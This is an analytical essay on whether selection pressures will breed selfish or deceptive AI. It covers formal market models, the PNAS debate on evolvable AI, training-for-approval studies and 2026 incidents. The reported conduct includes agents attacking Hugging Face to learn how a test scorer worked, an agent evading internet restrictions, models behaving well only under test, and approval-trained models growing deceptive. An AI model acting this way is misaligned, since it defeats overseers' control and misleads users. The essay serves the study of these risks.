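Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information, often to the detriment of others, whether or not the individual intends this. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which by one estimate accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. The lions don't understand genetics, but those that kill cubs leave more descendants. He expects selection to favour, in the same way, AI systems that seem more useful than they are, gather influence or make themselves hard to remove. A system built into a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one the company can easily switch off.

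Under this definition, an AI that takes somebody's job often counts as selfish. That makes the third premise almost true by definition, since anything that selection spreads is good at spreading. The alarming version of the premise, in which AI systems lie and resist being switched off, needs separate evidence that these behaviours help them spread.

Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition, under which an AI is selfish if its own survival is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Selection can work against this kind of selfishness. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and they often kill aggressive ones or prevent them from breeding. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that animals evolved a drive for dominance because they had to compete for resources, so an AI could reason like a person without having a person's desire for power.

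One objection is that a clever AI might work out how people select AI systems and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that the AI would already have to be selfish to do this. For selection to create the trait, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without its developers noticing and selecting against it. This is a fair reply to the claim that selection creates selfishness from nothing. But training on human writing could introduce the beginnings of selfishness, as Drexler accepts, and these would persist if selection failed to remove them.

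A second argument for expecting selfish AI, known as instrumental convergence, doesn't depend on selection. Almost any task requires a system to stay switched on, so a system that plans ahead may protect itself just to do its job. Boudry and Friederich mention this argument but leave it outside the scope of their paper. Even if the domestication argument is correct, then, it doesn't address one of the main reasons for concern.

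Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao (2026) titled a paper *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, and that claim is plausible even if the comparison with dogs is sound. Bulldogs are fully domesticated and usually gentle, but breeders who selected them for flat faces also gave them trouble breathing. Pilgrim's token market likewise made AI agents less accurate without making them selfish. Selection can do harm whenever the trait people reward is linked to another they fail to check.

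### A formal model

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that people who warned of catastrophe from AI had not produced a formal model of how it would happen. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) partly answers this complaint by modelling an economy in which machines make machines, although Ely and Szentes have no data to test the model against.

The economy has a fixed supply of electricity and many firms, each with one machine. A machine uses electricity to produce output, and its software divides the output between new machines and goods for people. Software of type h first makes h new machines, all running copies of the same software, and turns any remaining output into goods. Each machine lasts one round, so it must make one replacement to keep the number of machines steady. The best type for people is therefore h = 1.

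In an invented example, a machine with e units of electricity produces 4e/(1 + e) units of output, and the economy has 1,000 units of electricity. People do best with 1,000 machines. Each uses one unit of electricity and produces two units of output, one to replace itself and one as goods for people. A copying error then creates some machines with h = 1.1, which each make 1.1 new machines and only 0.9 units of goods. The effect depends on what buyers can see.

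**If the software is opaque**, buyers can't tell the machines apart, so all machines sell at the same price. When that price equals the price of a unit of goods, a firm loses nothing by making more machines and fewer goods, so it runs the faulty machine as usual. The faulty type grows 10% faster per round than the normal one and goes from one machine in 1,000 to half of them in about 73 rounds. In the only stable equilibrium, there are 3,000 machines, each with just enough electricity to replace itself, and people get nothing.

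**If the software is transparent**, buyers can refuse to pay for faulty machines. A firm that runs one earns 0.9 from its goods and nothing from its new machines, but pays 1 for electricity. It therefore leaves the machine unplugged, and the fault dies out. Buyers don't need to care about anyone else's welfare for this to work. Ely and Szentes prove that the best outcome for people can be stable in this case, provided that the price penalty on faulty machines is large enough.

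In the realistic case, which lies between these two, buyers see a noisy signal of how many new machines each machine has made. The main result is that any noise makes the good outcome unstable, however accurate the signal is, because small faults are disproportionately hard to detect. In the simplified calculation below, the signal is usually close to the truth and never wrong by more than 0.1. Buyers reject a machine's offspring only if that machine's signal is higher than a normal machine could produce.

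| Extra machines made per round | Chance that buyers detect the fault | Average number of accepted offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 0.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 0.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |

Reducing a fault to a tenth of its size cuts its advantage to a tenth but its chance of detection to a hundredth, so small faults spread even though large ones die out. A more accurate signal only reduces the size of the faults that escape detection.

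This is a serious result about markets, but it depends on machines copying their own software without anybody choosing or correcting the copies. AI companies decide which weights to copy, and they can compare each new model with a fixed standard, so a small bias need not build up over generations. The stability analysis also doesn't show how quickly things would go wrong. In the third row, the faulty type would take about 1,400 rounds to grow from one in 1,000 machines to half of them, and people would probably notice the shortage of goods before that process finished. The model has no government that could respond. However, Ely and Szentes let people keep control of the electricity, which they consider a best case for humans.

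Another formal model suggests that human judgment does not have to be perfect. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) finds a minimum accuracy with which people must direct their support to AI systems that benefit them. Below that minimum, selection favours systems with no alignment, meaning that none of their behaviour benefits people. Selection can also favour a mixture of aligned and self-directed behaviour, if the mixture grows faster in the long run than either kind alone. In both models, a market's safety depends on how well people can tell AI systems apart, but the models differ on whether any accuracy short of perfection is enough.

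### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the journal *PNAS*. They accept that people now breed AI systems, but think this is more dangerous than breeding animals. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers selected for traits that did not affect their control over an animal's reproduction. Developers select for intelligence, which could help an AI system deceive people and escape their control. Each system that succeeded would make the next generation harder to contain.

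The article also warns that attempts to control reproduction select most strongly for ways to escape that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million self-copying programs are at large, and ten of them can evade deletion. A sweep that deletes 99.9% of the others leaves about 1,000 of them, so the evaders make up about 1% of the survivors. If the programs multiply again in the same proportions, evaders will make up about 91% of the survivors of a second sweep. But this requires a population that already copies itself and contains evaders. As long as people make every copy, a company does not start this process by deleting an unwanted model.

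In a short commentary replying to the article, *Domesticated, not feral* (2026), Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought the article had overstated how close it was. Müller and colleagues answered that breeders can go wrong even while they are in control, because they will have to rely on tests of outward behaviour, which can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

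If a model fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the fault. With 100 million uses a day, the model would then fail about 100 times a day. Selection can't remove this fault either, because a developer who compares the model with a perfectly safe one will usually see identical results. More testing would help with random failures, but not if the model recognises tests and behaves well only during them.

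Müller and colleagues also argued that AI systems can gain leverage over people by deceiving them, which might help the systems gain the ability to reproduce with variation. AI agents have already copied themselves in tests. Müller and colleagues accept that such copying isn't evolution, but it removes one obstacle to the ecosystem scenario.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to judge AI systems from the outside and that this carries some risk. He again compares developers to breeders who worked before genetics was understood, but the comparison is less reassuring than he suggests. A breeder can watch one dog for years, and a dog that bites harms only the people near it, whereas a company may distribute a faulty model to millions of users in a day.

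Boudry also denies that a language model can deceive in the biological sense. When a moth's wings mimic something else, the mimicry helps the moth spread its genes. But according to Boudry, nothing about a deployed model's future depends on whether it fools anyone. This overlooks the market, where flattery that wins users can affect which chatbots a company keeps and copies. He is right, though, that this selection doesn't give a chatbot a desire to survive.

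The two sides disagree most about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues argue that if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this approach leaves out the harm of doing without a technology. For example, opposition to nuclear energy led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel air pollution. Yet he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents, which is the rule that matters most for preventing the ecosystem scenario.

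Müller's group wants to go further and put all AI reproduction under central human control, which the research centre's summary says must be "absolute and complete". That would be a drastic change, because anyone can now download an open-weight model, copy it and modify it, and developers have put nearly two million models on Hugging Face. According to The Living Library, the group also proposes to treat variants of models as genetic material and to change selection pressures so that they work against deception. Changing the selection pressures would be useful even if nobody could control all the copying.

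Rana and Singh have a more practical proposal for assessing the whole system around a model. They would check five things:

- whether the system can start copies of itself;
- whether changes to its prompts, memory, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it can make such changes;
- whether rewards, sales or evasion of control favour some versions over others;
- whether it has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

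The letter's proposed rules would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each version's ancestry, and would forbid agents from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. These rules are clear enough to enforce, although the letter does not propose numerical limits for the five properties.

### Breeding for approval

Domestication can protect people only if they reward the traits they really want. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the effects of rewarding success with an audience. They trained language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using feedback from other language models that played the customers, voters and readers. As the trained models became more successful, they also became less honest.

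| Setting | Gain in success | Rise in bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% larger vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. No one rewarded lying itself, but some lies apparently pleased the audience, so training for approval strengthened them. The Price equation describes the same kind of side effect in a population. But the developers changed the weights of individual models through training, so the experiment is not an example of selection among competing models.

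The percentages are relative, so they can make the increases seem larger than they are. A rise of 188.6% would take disinformation from 2% of posts to about 6%. Real audiences might also be harder or easier to fool than simulated ones. The results still weaken the comparison with dogs, because an owner can see whether a dog is obedient, but a reader often can't tell whether a post is true.

Developers can respond by testing for honesty and other desirable traits, but the tests become a selection pressure too. Eicher (2026) modelled this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using populations of imaginary AI models. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for its effect on the alignment test score and another for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it raises the score but does harm. Models with higher scores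 leave more descendants.

Let ρ be the correlation between the two numbers. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, the share of all beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π).

Deceptive beliefs, which raise the test score but are harmful, make up 25% of all beliefs if the test is worthless (ρ = 0) and about 10% if ρ is 0.8. Half of all beliefs raise the score, so deceptive beliefs are twice as common among those that do. A test with a correlation of 0.8 would be excellent by most standards, but about a fifth of the beliefs it rewards would still be harmful.

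In the simulations, deceptive beliefs rose to about 35% when the test was worthless and disappeared when it was perfect. The strength of selection had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, and mainly determined how quickly the population stabilized. Under strong selection, populations whose beliefs could mutate ended with test scores 38% higher than populations without mutation. But in the populations with mutation, stronger selection slightly lowered the models' true value.

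In another version, 10% of the beliefs came from a group that was typically harmful but scored well, and 32% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection may not explain the whole difference between these figures, because the second counts every harmful belief that scores well, including any from the other groups. Eicher then tried several remedies.

| Change | Test score | True value | Share of deceptive beliefs |
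|---|---|---|---|
| New questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs | No clear change | Fell by 0.060 | Not among the reported changes |
| Evaluators who get better at recognising value | Fell by 0.101 | Rose by 0.048, of borderline significance | Fell by 4.4 percentage points |
| Both of these, plus mutation | No clear change | Rose by 0.122 | Fell by 8.7 percentage points |

Better evaluation helped by itself, but it lowered the scores on which developers compete, so a company would have a commercial reason to avoid it. Combining all three changes removed that drawback. Eicher did not test the changes in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary. The simulation also assumes that evaluators get better, which is the hard part in practice, and it did not include any actual AI systems. It still shows that a fixed test is a poor safeguard, because selection keeps whatever passes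 and puts no further pressure on harmful traits that pass.

### Whether competition overrides restraint

Hendrycks's first premise is the easiest to compare with events. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as its models improve. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer reported the change under the title *The end of voluntary pauses*. This is close to what Hendrycks predicted, since a company that had presented itself as unusually careful made pausing depend on its lead over rivals.

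From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a test of hacking ability attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 20 July the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers. In an August 2026 investigation, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI lost control of what these agents did even though it controlled their reproduction, since they came from its own training and not from generations of self-copying programs.

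OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, dated 31 August, reported that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause six months earlier.

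The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and within days began a broader pause than its last, halting all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the decision to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

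On 28 September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users had authorised. OpenAI shelved it despite having put a great deal of work into it and facing strong rivals. The decision is a clear example of the selection Boudry and Friederich describe, in which developers reject unruly systems as breeders reject unruly animals. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had also delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns.

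Competition therefore doesn't always override restraint, but these cases don't show that restraint will last. OpenAI and Anthropic paused only after their systems had already attacked or probed outside organisations. OpenAI's August pause also lasted just two weeks, while a leading model typically stays ahead for seven, so the pause put little of the company's position at risk. OpenAI held back much less with the original GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, it classified the model as its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected customers, while limiting access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

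The broader pause in September was a harder test because OpenAI's rivals did not pause. Reuters reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access. Investors do not seem to have abandoned OpenAI. On 29 September, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. It is too early to tell whether customers will be as patient.

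Some company leaders have tried to make restraint less of a competitive disadvantage by asking rivals to share it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

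Auditors could help with premise 3 as well as premise 1 if they find faults that customers can't see. They would also need to examine how a model was made. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra removes one model from the market, but OpenAI still has the methods and data that produced it. Unless the company finds out which of them made the model exceed its limits, the next model may have the same fault and happen to pass the tests.
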